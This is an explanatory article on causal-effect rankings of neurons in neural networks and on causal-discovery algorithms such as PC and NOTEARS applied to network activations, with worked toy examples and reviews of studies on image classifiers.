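# Causal discovery and causal-effect rankings of neurons in large neural networks

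## What it means to rank neurons by causal effect

A causal-effect ranking orders the internal parts of a trained neural network by how much the network's output changes when an experimenter changes each part. Researchers make these rankings because the networks are too big to read through. A language model, which takes a text and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and designers don't assign roles to them. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and researchers have to discover any resulting division of labour afterwards.

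Ranking neurons by causal effect borrows from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would happen if someone changed something, rather than with which things tend to occur together. Epidemiologists use it to study drugs and diseases. It is unusually easy to apply to a neural network, because the experimenter can read, freeze or overwrite any part of the network as often as necessary.

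### The parts

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and outputs the result, a single number called its activation. In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next.

Most language models use a different layout, the transformer. For each token of the text a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one layer's step as a sum:

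new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads produce the attention output and are the only parts of the model that carry information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It computes a wide hidden layer of neurons from the stream, then converts their activations back into a vector of the stream's width. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

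In a transformer, a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP block, though usage varies. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), applies the word to any coordinate of any activation vector. According to the survey, the MLP's hidden layer is 1.5 to 4 times as wide as the stream, so a model with 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers and hidden layers four times that width has 524,288 neurons. It has far fewer attention heads. "Component" covers neurons, attention heads, whole MLP blocks, the filters of image classifiers and any other part of a network that someone scores.

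### A causal model whose equations are known

A structural causal model is a set of variables, some of which take their values from outside the model. Each of the other variables has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

Neural networks fit this definition easily. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states as a proposition that every feed-forward network has a corresponding structural causal model, in which the neurons are the variables, the computations of each layer are the equations, and whatever produced the input is external to the model. The equations contain no noise, so the input fully determines the output. For this reason, *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) drops the usual average over random disturbances.

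An epidemiologist has to estimate a causal model from patchy data. According to McGrath and colleagues, someone studying a neural network is in almost the opposite position. The investigator knows the causal model down to the individual parameter, can read all the variables at once and can run long chains of interventions quickly, but there are a huge number of parameters and they have no obvious meaning.

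An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Formally, it replaces the variable's equation with a constant, written do(Z = z′). This can change anything downstream of Z but nothing upstream. An ablation is an intervention meant to remove a component's signal by replacing its value with zero, its average, or its value on another input. The choice of replacement affects the result.

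Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known. But these facts consist of weight matrices and activation functions, and a person can have them all without understanding why the model answered as it did. Researchers want a much shorter causal account that is still faithful to the full one. Ranking components is one way to decide what to include in it.

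### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these ideas to gender bias in language models. In its worked example, the model continues the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" with a probability of about 3.1% and "she" with about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The paper expresses the total effect of the swap as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

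To measure how much of the word's effect passes through a neuron, Vig and colleagues treat the neuron as a mediator, something that the input influences and that in turn influences the output. They compare this to a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the illness, so the drug affects the illness both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they leave "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man" instead, and record the change in the output. To measure the direct effect, which is everything that bypasses the neuron, they change "nurse" to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

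Researchers can run the same sentence through a network again after changing a neuron and compare the two results. A clinical trial can't make this comparison for a single patient, who either took the drug or didn't.

Papers use the terms for these effects differently, which easily confuses newcomers. Mueller and colleagues define a component's indirect effect as the output measure on a normal run minus the same measure after the experimenter overwrites the component. McGrath and colleagues run the same experiment, but they subtract in the other order and call the result the component's *total* effect. The names differ because Mueller and colleagues treat the input as the cause and the component as an intermediate step, while McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause. For McGrath and colleagues, the direct effect is the change in the output when every other component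 keeps its normal value, and the indirect effect is the change that passes through later components. Rankings normally use the number from the shared experiment. With Mueller and colleagues' order of subtraction, a positive effect means that the component was pushing the measure up.

A component can have a large direct effect on the output but no total effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component. In the first case, which they call self-repair, f outputs 0 while x is intact and u if x is disturbed. Zeroing x then leaves y at u, so the total effect is zero. Zeroing x while holding f at 0 changes y from u to 0, so the direct effect is the whole output. In the second case, erasure, f always equals −x. The output is then zero for any value of x, so the total effect is again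 zero even though x feeds directly into the output.

Direct and indirect effects also don't have to add up to the total effect. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) treats the average total effect as the sum of the two, which is guaranteed to hold only when the direct and indirect routes don't interact. Suppose a neuron copies the input, and the output is the input multiplied by the neuron. Changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Changing either factor alone leaves the product at 0, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is 1. In the gender-bias experiments, the sum was still close to the total, which Vig and colleagues found surprising for a nonlinear model.

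Each of these effects is for a single input, so researchers average over a set of inputs to score a neuron in general. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), for example, scores single coordinates of attention-head outputs by the average drop in the log-probability of the target answer when the coordinate is set to zero. The average depends on which inputs are included, and positive and negative effects can cancel. A neuron that raises the measure by 5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 5 on the other half has an average effect of zero, the same score as a neuron that has no effect on any input.

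### Connection, strength and order

Work on important neurons tends to conflate three questions. The first is which components influence which others, and the answer is a graph. The second is how strong a given influence is, and the answer is a number that is specific to an intervention, an output measure and a set of inputs. The third is which components a person with limited time should look at first.

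Geiger and colleagues define one variable as a parent of another if, under at least one setting of all the remaining variables, changing the first changes the second. Trained weights are seldom exactly zero, so by this test almost every neuron connects to almost everything it feeds, and the full graph looks much like the wiring diagram. That is one reason to look for a more selective test. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) includes a relation among neurons only if it passes a counterfactual test in a given context, and contrasts this with structures that other researchers derive from connectivity, activations or correlations.

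The strength of a causal influence is separate from its existence, because an influence that exists under some unusual setting can be zero on every input used in practice. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure how much an input affects the output of a network that has already learned its function. They explicitly distinguish this from structure learning, which tries to work out from data whether feature A causes feature B or the reverse. Discovery algorithms, which infer a graph from recorded activations, do structure learning, and a graph without effect sizes on its arrows is not enough to rank neurons.

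A neuron's rank depends on the purpose of the ranking as well as the strength of the neuron's effect. Mueller and colleagues distinguish three aims: explaining a behaviour, checking a hypothesis about its mechanism, and finding a place to edit the model. For editing, any neuron that strongly changes the output may be enough, but explaining a behaviour requires finding the neurons that normally produce it, which may be different neurons.

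### The argument for reading the top of the list

Two papers on classifiers put the hope plainly. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) proposes to intervene on a classifier's inputs, watch its internal states, and so identify the nodes or connections that most influence its predictions. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) intervenes on weights, tests the effects for statistical significance, and picks out the most influential nodes of a layer that way. Spelled out, the reasoning behind this kind of work goes roughly as follows:

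1. A given behaviour depends on a small number of relationships inside the network.
2. Causal methods can find those relationships.
3. The components at the top of a causal-effect ranking explain the behaviour.

To test whether a behaviour depends on only a few relationships, researchers can keep a small group of components, ablate everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives. Vig and colleagues describe their gender-bias effects as sparse, with much of the effect in relatively few components. Their result is weaker evidence of this dependence than it appears, because scores measured one component at a time can be concentrated in a few components while the behaviour depends entirely on others.

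To show that the methods find the right relationships, researchers need some known answer to check against. They can build a network whose mechanism they already know and see whether the method recovers it. Otherwise, they can repeat the procedure on fresh samples and see whether it produces the same graph or list, though a method can make the same mistake every time.

The claim about the top of the ranking needs the most evidence. Mueller and colleagues warn that identifying influential components is not enough to understand a mechanism. They want an explanation that uses as little of the network as possible, holds over a wide range of data, covers the behaviour in question and little else, and stays faithful to the original model. If people will read the explanation, it should also make sense to them. Testing for these properties involves removing or keeping the top components *together*,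 trying new inputs, and checking how the same intervention affects other behaviours. A ranking alone provides none of this evidence, because it comes from changing each component separately while leaving the others in place.

### Five neurons worked out in full

A network small enough to do by hand shows how the argument can break. The input x is 0 or 1. Five neurons, h1 to h5, each copy it, and the output is

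y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 5·h3 − 5·h4 + 0·h5

At x = 0 everything is 0. At x = 1 the minimum of 1 and 2 is 1, the next two terms cancel, and y = 1. So the network reproduces its input through h1 and h2. Either one alone would be enough, because the minimum caps their sum at 1.

Recorded activations don't distinguish the five neurons. Each activation equals x, so each correlates perfectly with y, including that of h5, whose weight is zero. A more sophisticated correlational score doesn't help. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* reports its ablation score alongside one that sorts a neuron's activations into eight bands and measures how much knowing the band reduces uncertainty about the label. That second score would also be the same for all five neurons.

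Interventions do better, up to a point. At x = 1:

| Neurons set to zero | y afterwards | Effect (clean minus ablated) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h3 | −4 | 5 |
| h4 | 6 | −5 |
| h5 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 |
| h3 and h4 | 1 | 0 |

Ranked by the size of their single-neuron effects, h3 and h4 tie for first, and h1, h2 and h5 tie for last. The numbers in the table are correct, and zeroing h3 alone does change y to −4. But zeroing h3 and h4 together leaves y at 1, so the pair is not necessary for the behaviour. It is not sufficient either, because y falls to 0 when the other three neurons are zeroed. The pair h1 and h2 is both necessary and sufficient, yet the ranking places these two neurons level with h5, which has no influence on the output.

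The parent test from *Causal Abstraction* does distinguish h1 from h5. Changing h1 changes y when h2 is zero, but changing h5 never changes y, whatever values the other neurons take. A correct graph would therefore have arrows to y from h1, h2, h3 and h4, but not from h5. It would not show which of those four arrows carry the answer.

The ranking has two separate faults. It misses h1 and h2 because they are redundant. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on one component at a time systematically miss such causes, and that networks are likely to contain them, since the many outputs of an MLP block act at once and some of them probably have similar effects. The ranking also overrates h3 and h4, giving both high scores even though their effects cancel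 out.

Averaging over inputs doesn't fix the ranking. At x = 0 the neurons are already at zero, so zeroing them changes nothing, and the averages over the two inputs are 0, 0, 2.5, −2.5 and 0, which give the same ranking as before. Using a different replacement value improves the ranking slightly. Copying h1's activation from the run on x = 1 into the run on x = 0 (an activation patch) raises y from 0 to 1, so h1 no longer ties with h5. But the same patch on h3 or h4 moves y by 5, so those two still rank highest.

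This example uses weights chosen to cancel exactly, and experiments on real models are needed to find out how often training produces anything similar. But it shows that an account of the behaviour can be wrong even when the ranking of single neurons is perfectly accurate.

Testing every group of neurons resolves the problem in this network, because five neurons form only 31 groups, ten of them pairs. Mueller and colleagues point out that scoring N components one at a time takes on the order of N runs of the model, while scoring every possible set takes on the order of 2 to the power N. Testing every group is therefore infeasible with half a million neurons, and the obvious way to choose which groups to try is to start with the neurons that scored highest alone. In the five-neuron network, such a search would start with h3 and h4, and the single-neuron scores would provide no reason to try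 h1 with h2.

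## How a causal graph is inferred from recorded activations

A graph of how neurons influence each other could narrow the search for groups worth testing. For instance, if two neurons feed the same later neuron, it makes sense to try removing them together. Causal discovery tries to infer such a graph from data, usually without experiments. For a neural network, the researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.

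The methods come from fields where, according to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), experiments are often difficult and expensive while passively collected data is abundant. Experiments on a neural network are easy to run, so the case for passive methods is weaker. Passive methods are still efficient, because one set of recordings covers every neuron at once.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works by elimination. Two variables are independent if the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. They are independent *given* a third variable if this holds among cases where the third has the same value. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

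1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables.
2. Test each pair for independence, and delete the edge if the two are independent.
3. Test the remaining pairs given one other variable, then given two, and so on, choosing these other variables from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. Delete the edge as soon as some set makes the pair independent, and note that set. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left.
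4. Find each triple A – B – C in which A and C have no edge between them. If B was not in the set that separated A from C, draw the arrows A → B ← C.
5. Orient any remaining edge whose opposite direction would create a cycle or a new pattern of the form A → B ← C.

Suppose A has variance 1, B = A + noise and C = B + noise, with independent noise terms that also have variance 1. All three pairs are correlated, so step 2 deletes no edges. But C depends on A only through B, so A and C are independent given B, and step 3 deletes the edge between them. Step 4 draws no arrows because B was the variable that made A and C independent. The output is the undirected graph A – B – C. No independence test could determine the directions, because A ← B ← C and A ← B → C imply exactly the same independences as the true graph, A → B → C.

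PC does find the edge directions if A and C are independent causes of B. Step 2 then deletes the edge between A and C without conditioning on B, and step 4 draws A → B ← C.

PC provably finds the right graph, up to this kind of ambiguity, if it has perfect information about independence and the assumptions discussed below hold. Tests on real data are sometimes wrong, and an early mistake changes which tests PC runs later, so the result can depend on the order of the columns. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the expression levels of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast organisms, using 25 random column orders. Each run gave roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of them appeared under every order, but about 2,000 appeared in half of the orders or fewer. They also used each graph to rank gene pairs by estimated causal effect, and compared the rankings with gene-knockout experiments. Some rankings did much better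 than one already published from the same data, and others were indistinguishable from random guessing.

Their fix, PC-stable, updates the neighbour sets only between rounds of step 3, so the undirected graph no longer depends on column order. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016), this requires more tests and a longer running time.

### NOTEARS

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the sequence of tests with one optimisation problem. Their method, NOTEARS, predicts each variable as a weighted sum of the others. The weights form a matrix W, in which entry w<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j. With n rows of data in a table X and d variables, NOTEARS looks for the W that minimises

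(1/2n)·‖X − XW‖² + λ·Σ|w<sub>ij</sub>|, subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The squared expression is the prediction error. The sum of absolute weights, multiplied by a constant λ, penalises arrows and shrinks weak ones to zero. The condition on the right rules out cycles. Without it, the best fit would predict every variable from all the others.

W∘W is W with every entry squared, which makes all the entries non-negative. The matrix exponential exp(M) is the series I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix. Each diagonal entry of Mᵏ is the sum of all routes of k arrows from one variable back to itself, each weighted by the product of its entries. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal. A graph without cycles has no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace, which is exactly d.

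In the three-variable chain, arrows of weight 1 from A to B and from B to C give a trace of 3, so the condition holds. Adding an arrow of weight 0.5 from C back to A creates a loop whose squared weights multiply to 0.25. The loop is counted once from each of its three starting points, giving 0.75, which is divided by 6 to add 0.125 to the trace. Paths that go round the loop more than once add a tiny amount more. The expression is smooth, so a standard numerical solver can push it towards zero while improving the fit. At the end, NOTEARS sets small weights to zero.

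Unlike PC, NOTEARS can find the directions in this chain. The table gives the total unexplained variance under each of three candidate graphs, ignoring the penalty.

| Graph | Original units | A multiplied by 10 | All variances set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C (true) | 3 | 102 | 1.83 |
| A ← B → C | 3.5 | 53 | 1.83 |
| A ← B ← C | 4.17 | 53.67 | 1.83 |

In the original units, the true graph has the lowest error. Changing the units of A gives a wrong graph the lowest error, and standardising the variables leaves three graphs tied. NOTEARS inferred the edge directions from the variances, which happen to increase along the chain in this example.

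Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this explains much of the method's success on benchmarks. They define varsortability as the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. NOTEARS did very well on the raw simulated data and far worse once they standardised it. A crude baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on its predecessors matched NOTEARS on the raw data. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues had run NOTEARS on protein data from the same original study. It returned 16 edges and needed 22 corrections to match the accepted network, which has 20 edges, so an empty graph would have needed two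 fewer.

The units of a neuron's activation are partly arbitrary too. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs a neuron's weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. But the variance of the neuron's activation grows a hundredfold, which may cause NOTEARS to reverse arrows in its graph. PC avoids this problem if its independence tests are unaffected by scale, as the usual correlation-based tests are.

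### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Another family of methods gets direction from time. X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what the past of Y already allows. Transfer entropy expresses the same idea as information:

T(X→Y) = I(Y<sub>t</sub> ; X<sub>t−1</sub> | Y<sub>t−1</sub>)

This is how much the previous value of X reduces uncertainty about the current value of Y when the previous value of Y is already known.

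Transfer entropy requires a time order, and a feed-forward network has no obvious one. Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, used the order of the training examples. They converted each neuron's output to 0 or 1 with a threshold and measured how well a neuron's value on one example predicted a connected neuron's value on the next. They then used these scores to adjust the weight updates, with the aim of speeding up training. This ordering doesn't work for explaining a trained network. If the weights are fixed and the examples arrive in random order, activations on one example carry no information about activations on the next, so the transfer entropy is zero for every pair of neurons, however strong their connection.

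Layer order is a more natural choice, and Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, part of an online catalogue of methods for checking explanations of neural networks, treats earlier layers as the past. But a neuron in layer 5 has no value in earlier layers, since it computes one activation per pass at each token position. The catalogue therefore conditions on the other components that could influence Y and measures how much X adds to the prediction of Y. In the five-neuron network from the previous section, this measure is zero for every neuron, because any one of the others already determines the output.

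Token position could serve as a third time axis for language models, since it gives each neuron a history. However, it would mostly capture influence from one word to the next, while the influence of one MLP neuron on another at the same position happens within a single time step. Prediction is also different from causation, whichever time axis a researcher chooses. Moldovan and colleagues distinguish information transfer, which concerns how well a target can be predicted from observations of its source, from causality, which concerns whether intervening on the source changes the target.

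### The assumptions, tested on a neural network

The PC algorithm assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and no unrecorded common causes, as *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* (2021) notes. Researchers in most sciences have to argue for these assumptions on general grounds, but the equations of a neural network are known, so researchers can work out whether the assumptions hold.

Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. A network satisfies this almost trivially, because fixing all of a neuron's inputs makes its activation a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The network's whole input has to count as one variable, however, because its words or pixels are correlated for reasons outside the network.

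Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that variables are independent *only* where the graph requires it. A neuron's inputs determine its activation, which makes the Markov condition easy to satisfy but makes faithfulness fail. Once the inputs are given, the activation is fixed, so it is independent of everything, including the later neurons that it drives. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) state in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that deterministic relations always violate faithfulness.

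*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. X and Z are independent given Y, so PC correctly deletes the edge between them. But Y and Z are also independent given X, because X determines Y, so PC deletes the edge between Y and Z too, leaving Z unconnected to either of its causes. In the same way, if X were a network's input, Y a neuron and Z a noisy measurement of the neuron's effect, PC would miss that effect.

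PC-stable removes every edge in the five-neuron network. All five neurons and the output y copy the input, so any one of these six recorded variables determines the other five. PC-stable starts with an edge between every pair, 15 in total. The first round tests each pair without conditioning and keeps all 15 edges, because every pair is perfectly correlated. The next round conditions on one variable at a time. For example, h1 and y are both 0 when h2 is 0 and both 1 when h2 is 1. Neither varies once h2 is fixed, so they are independent given h2. The same argument applies to any pair and any third variable. PC-stable doesn't update the neighbour sets until the round is over, so every pair has a third variable to condition on and loses its edge.

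The original PC algorithm updates the neighbour sets after each deletion, so by the end two connected variables have no other neighbours to condition on, and the edge between them survives. These are whichever two variables come last in the column order. With the order h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, y, the surviving edge connects h5 to y, although h5 is the one neuron with no influence on the output.

These results assume a perfect test. A test based on partial correlations cannot be computed here, because the correlation between two constants is zero divided by zero. Software can then err in the other direction by adding spurious edges. Tetrad's manual page *PCD*, which covers a variant of PC designed for deterministic data, describes standard PC producing large clusters of such edges around deterministically related variables.

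In a real language model, one neuron's activation rarely determines another's, and users can limit the size of the conditioning sets. But small sets cause a different error, leaving false edges between neurons in the same MLP layer. These neurons take their input from the same residual stream, so their activations are correlated even though none of them causes another. To delete the edge between two of them, PC may have to condition on a large part of the stream, which can be thousands of numbers wide. If the conditioning set is large enough to determine the neurons' inputs, PC deletes the false edge, but it also deletes the true edges from these neurons to later ones.

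Besides determinism, *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists cancelling paths and XOR-type connections as threats to faithfulness. The XOR of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the bits are independent coin flips, neither alone carries any information about the result, so PC deletes the edges between each bit and the result in its first round. Reisach and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely when a simulation draws its weights independently. Their reasoning doesn't carry over to trained networks, because training adjusts the weights together to reduce a shared error. The erasure described by McGrath and colleagues, in which a later component removes what an earlier one wrote, is an example of such cancellation.

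Near-violations matter as well, because a test on limited data can't distinguish a weak dependence from none. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) gives an example in which the total effect of X on Z is 0.04. With 10,000 samples, the test fails to detect this dependence in most simulations, and the resulting graph can be wrong without containing any contradiction that would reveal the error. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) states that good results are guaranteed only if dependences exceed a threshold that scales as √(log p / n) for p variables and n samples. If a neuron has thousands of inputs that each contribute a little, its dependence on any one of them is unlikely to exceed that threshold.

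An algorithm can sometimes recover the right graph despite a violation. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which the algorithm succeeds because it never runs the one test that would lead to an error. This depends on there being only one violation, whereas a neural network has one at every neuron whose inputs are recorded.

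Causal sufficiency, the remaining assumption, requires that no unrecorded variable influences two or more recorded ones. Recording only MLP neurons violates this assumption because each omitted attention head writes to a stream that all later neurons read. The omitted heads' influence looks like noise, which keeps the recorded neurons from determining one another exactly. But the methods need noise that is independent across neurons, and a missing head affects many neurons at once. Recording every component removes this shared noise, but the recorded components then determine one another exactly again.

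The FCI algorithm allows for hidden common causes and returns a graph with less definite edges. However, it begins by running PC and also relies on faithfulness.

Zheng and colleagues point out that NOTEARS doesn't need faithfulness. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) gives one condition under which the true weights uniquely minimise the expected squared error: the noise terms are independent, with equal variances greater than zero. Activations have no noise terms, so they don't meet this condition. In the five-neuron network, a weight of 1 to y from either h1 or h5 alone predicts the output perfectly. The penalty is the same for both, so the NOTEARS objective doesn't favour either.

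Roy and Karmakar also built a transformer that exactly reproduces the updates of a solver similar to NOTEARS. It reproduced the solver's wrong graphs as well as its right ones, so running the optimisation without error is not evidence that the resulting graph is correct.

### What is left to discover

Even if all the assumptions held, a perfect discovery algorithm with unlimited data would return little more than the network's dense wiring diagram, which the researcher already knows, including the direction of every connection.

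The method's settings make the graph sparse. In PC, the researcher chooses a significance level for the tests, and a stricter level usually gives fewer edges. In NOTEARS, the penalty λ and the final cut-off control the number of edges. More data tends to add edges in PC, because the tests can detect weaker influences. So "discovery" here means selecting the influences that are strong enough to detect with a particular set of inputs, amount of data and threshold.

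Such a selection can still be useful, but a missing edge doesn't show that one neuron has no influence on another, and the number of edges depends as much on the threshold as on the network.

### The cost of searching all pairs

A language model with 28 layers of 8,960 neurons has 250,880 neurons, which form about 31 billion pairs. Modern hardware can compute that many correlations, but at a significance level of 0.01, about 315 million pairs would pass by chance even if all the neurons were independent. If most edges survive, each pair has up to 250,878 possible conditioning variables in the next round of PC, for a total of nearly 8 quadrillion tests. At a million tests per second, this round would take about 250 years.

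Colombo and Maathuis describe PC as feasible for sparse graphs with up to thousands of variables. Its designers tested NOTEARS on at most 100 variables. For this model, the NOTEARS matrix would have about 63 billion entries, and each evaluation of the acyclicity condition would take roughly 16 quadrillion operations, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of variables.

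### Possible repairs

One response is to record whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of individual neurons, which cuts the number of variables from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. Grouping can also remove some of the problems caused by deterministic relationships. In an example from *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), one member of a group is an exact function of another. PC misses the link between the group and an outside variable when it is applied to the individual members, but finds it when it treats the group as a single variable with several coordinates. This helps only with determinism inside a group, and the output of an MLP block is still an exact function of the stream it reads. A graph of groups also can't rank individual neurons.

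Known layer order can also rule out arrows that run backwards or within a layer. Tetrad's version of PC accepts tiers of variables and lists of forbidden edges, and Roy and Karmakar's solver takes a mask of permitted arrows. This guarantees correct directions but saves little computation, since only about 1.1 billion of the 31 billion pairs in the example lie within a single layer. In NOTEARS, allowing only forward arrows makes cycles impossible, so the acyclicity condition is always satisfied and the method reduces to a separate penalised regression of each neuron on the neurons before it. Variances can no longer reverse an arrow, but the penalty still depends on scale, and the tie between h1 and h5 remains.

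Li and colleagues propose a search method that can handle deterministic relations. It replaces faithfulness with the weaker assumption that, among the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition, only the true graph has the fewest edges, up to the ambiguity in directions described earlier. An exhaustive search then finds the true graph, given enough data and some further mild conditions. Because exhaustive search is slow, their algorithm restricts it to the variables involved in deterministic relations and their neighbours, but in a fully recorded network that includes every variable. The assumption also fails in the five-neuron network, where five edges are enough to connect the six variables and many different sets of five satisfy the Markov condition.

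Adding a small independent random number to each neuron during the run stops the activations from determining one another. In the five-neuron network, h5 is then independent of y given the input, so PC can drop it for the right reason. Noise in h1 or h2 changes y when the input is 0, so with enough data PC can also find the arrows from those two neurons. But noise in h3 or h4 is multiplied by 5 before it reaches the output, which makes its contribution to the variance 25 times as large. The strongest arrows therefore still come from h3 and h4, even though they cancel each other out. The noise must be large enough for the tests to detect weak influences but small enough that the network still behaves as it normally does.

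Adding noise is already a form of intervention, and a researcher can go further by setting neurons to chosen values. A value chosen at random has no cause inside the network, so a later change that depends on it can't be due to a hidden common cause. Data collected this way removes the main obstacles to inferring direction and influence, but it doesn't shrink the search over groups.

Mechanistic Validity gives passive methods the more modest role of producing candidate graphs to test by activation patching. Its entry *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* proposes running them on the activations of attention heads and MLP layers, then comparing the result with a known circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that researchers believe carries out a behaviour. The sample command for NOTEARS uses 40 prompts, and the script for PC is only a placeholder.

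## What graphs inferred from activations have found

Most published causal graphs of neural networks take their arrows from the architecture and use recorded activations only to estimate the strength of each arrow. A few studies also infer the arrows from the activations. Both approaches produce fitted equations that approximate the network. Researchers can intervene in the equations or in the network itself, but an effect computed from the equations is a prediction that must be checked in the network.

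### Image classifiers with arrows from the architecture

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) wanted the variables in their graph to be concepts that people recognise, such as a head or a pair of feet, so they inserted several autoencoders into each image classifier. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses a layer's activations into a simpler code and rebuilds the activations from it. Here the code was a set of small images, each meant to pick out one visual feature. Training penalised changes to the classifier's output much more heavily than errors in the rebuilt activations, which allowed the autoencoders to learn codes that a person could interpret.

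To collect data, Harradon and colleagues ran images through the classifier and randomly set each coded image to zero with probability 0.1. They expected this to be safer than overwriting neurons directly, which can produce combinations of activations that no real picture would cause. They averaged each coded image into a single number and sorted the numbers into two bins. They then fitted a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. They drew arrows from every variable at one level to every variable at the next instead of inferring them, and left structure learning to future work.

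The training data included real interventions in the classifier, but the ranking was computed from the fitted Bayesian network. A feature's score is the change in the output's probability when the feature's value is fixed rather than left free. For VGG16, a standard image classifier trained for the study to detect pedestrians, the top feature scored 0.175. A feature that seemed to respond to a person's outline scored 0.097, and one that seemed to respond to feet scored 0.0007, so the paper suggests that visible feet may have little effect on the classifier's output.

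The highest of these scores at each level roughly halves with each step away from the output, from 0.175 at the deepest level to 0.097, 0.057, 0.028 and 0.017. VGG16 may work like this, but the fitted model could also produce the pattern by itself, because reducing every feature to two bins loses information at each level on the way to the output. Comparing the scores with the effect of zeroing the same features in VGG16 would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Harradon and colleagues report no such comparison.

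In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) worked with individual convolution filters. A filter scans an image for one pattern and outputs a grid of numbers, which they summarised by its overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). They drew an arrow from every filter in a layer to every filter in the next and fitted a regression for each filter. They could not use probability tables, because a filter with 256 direct causes, each either high or low, would need a table with 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) rows. They too added interventions to the data, by zeroing a random 10% of a layer's filters and recording the downstream effects.

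They then tested the fitted equations by using them as a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the fitted equations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |

Narendra and colleagues consider these results satisfactory, but equations that reproduce a network should also reproduce its mistakes. The LeNet-5 equations were 12.4 percentage points more accurate than LeNet-5, so the two must have classified at least 12.4% of the images differently. For ResNet-32, the equations and the network must have differed on at least 19.7% of the images. The VGG19 accuracies nearly match, but the equations and the network may still have classified different images correctly.

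Another version of the model represented each filter as 0 or 1. The best regressions predicted these values with an average accuracy of 98.7%, but together the equations classified images less accurately than random guessing. Narendra and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when each filter's grid of activations is reduced to one bit. The result shows that a graph can fail as a model of the network even when the equations for nearly all its variables are accurate.

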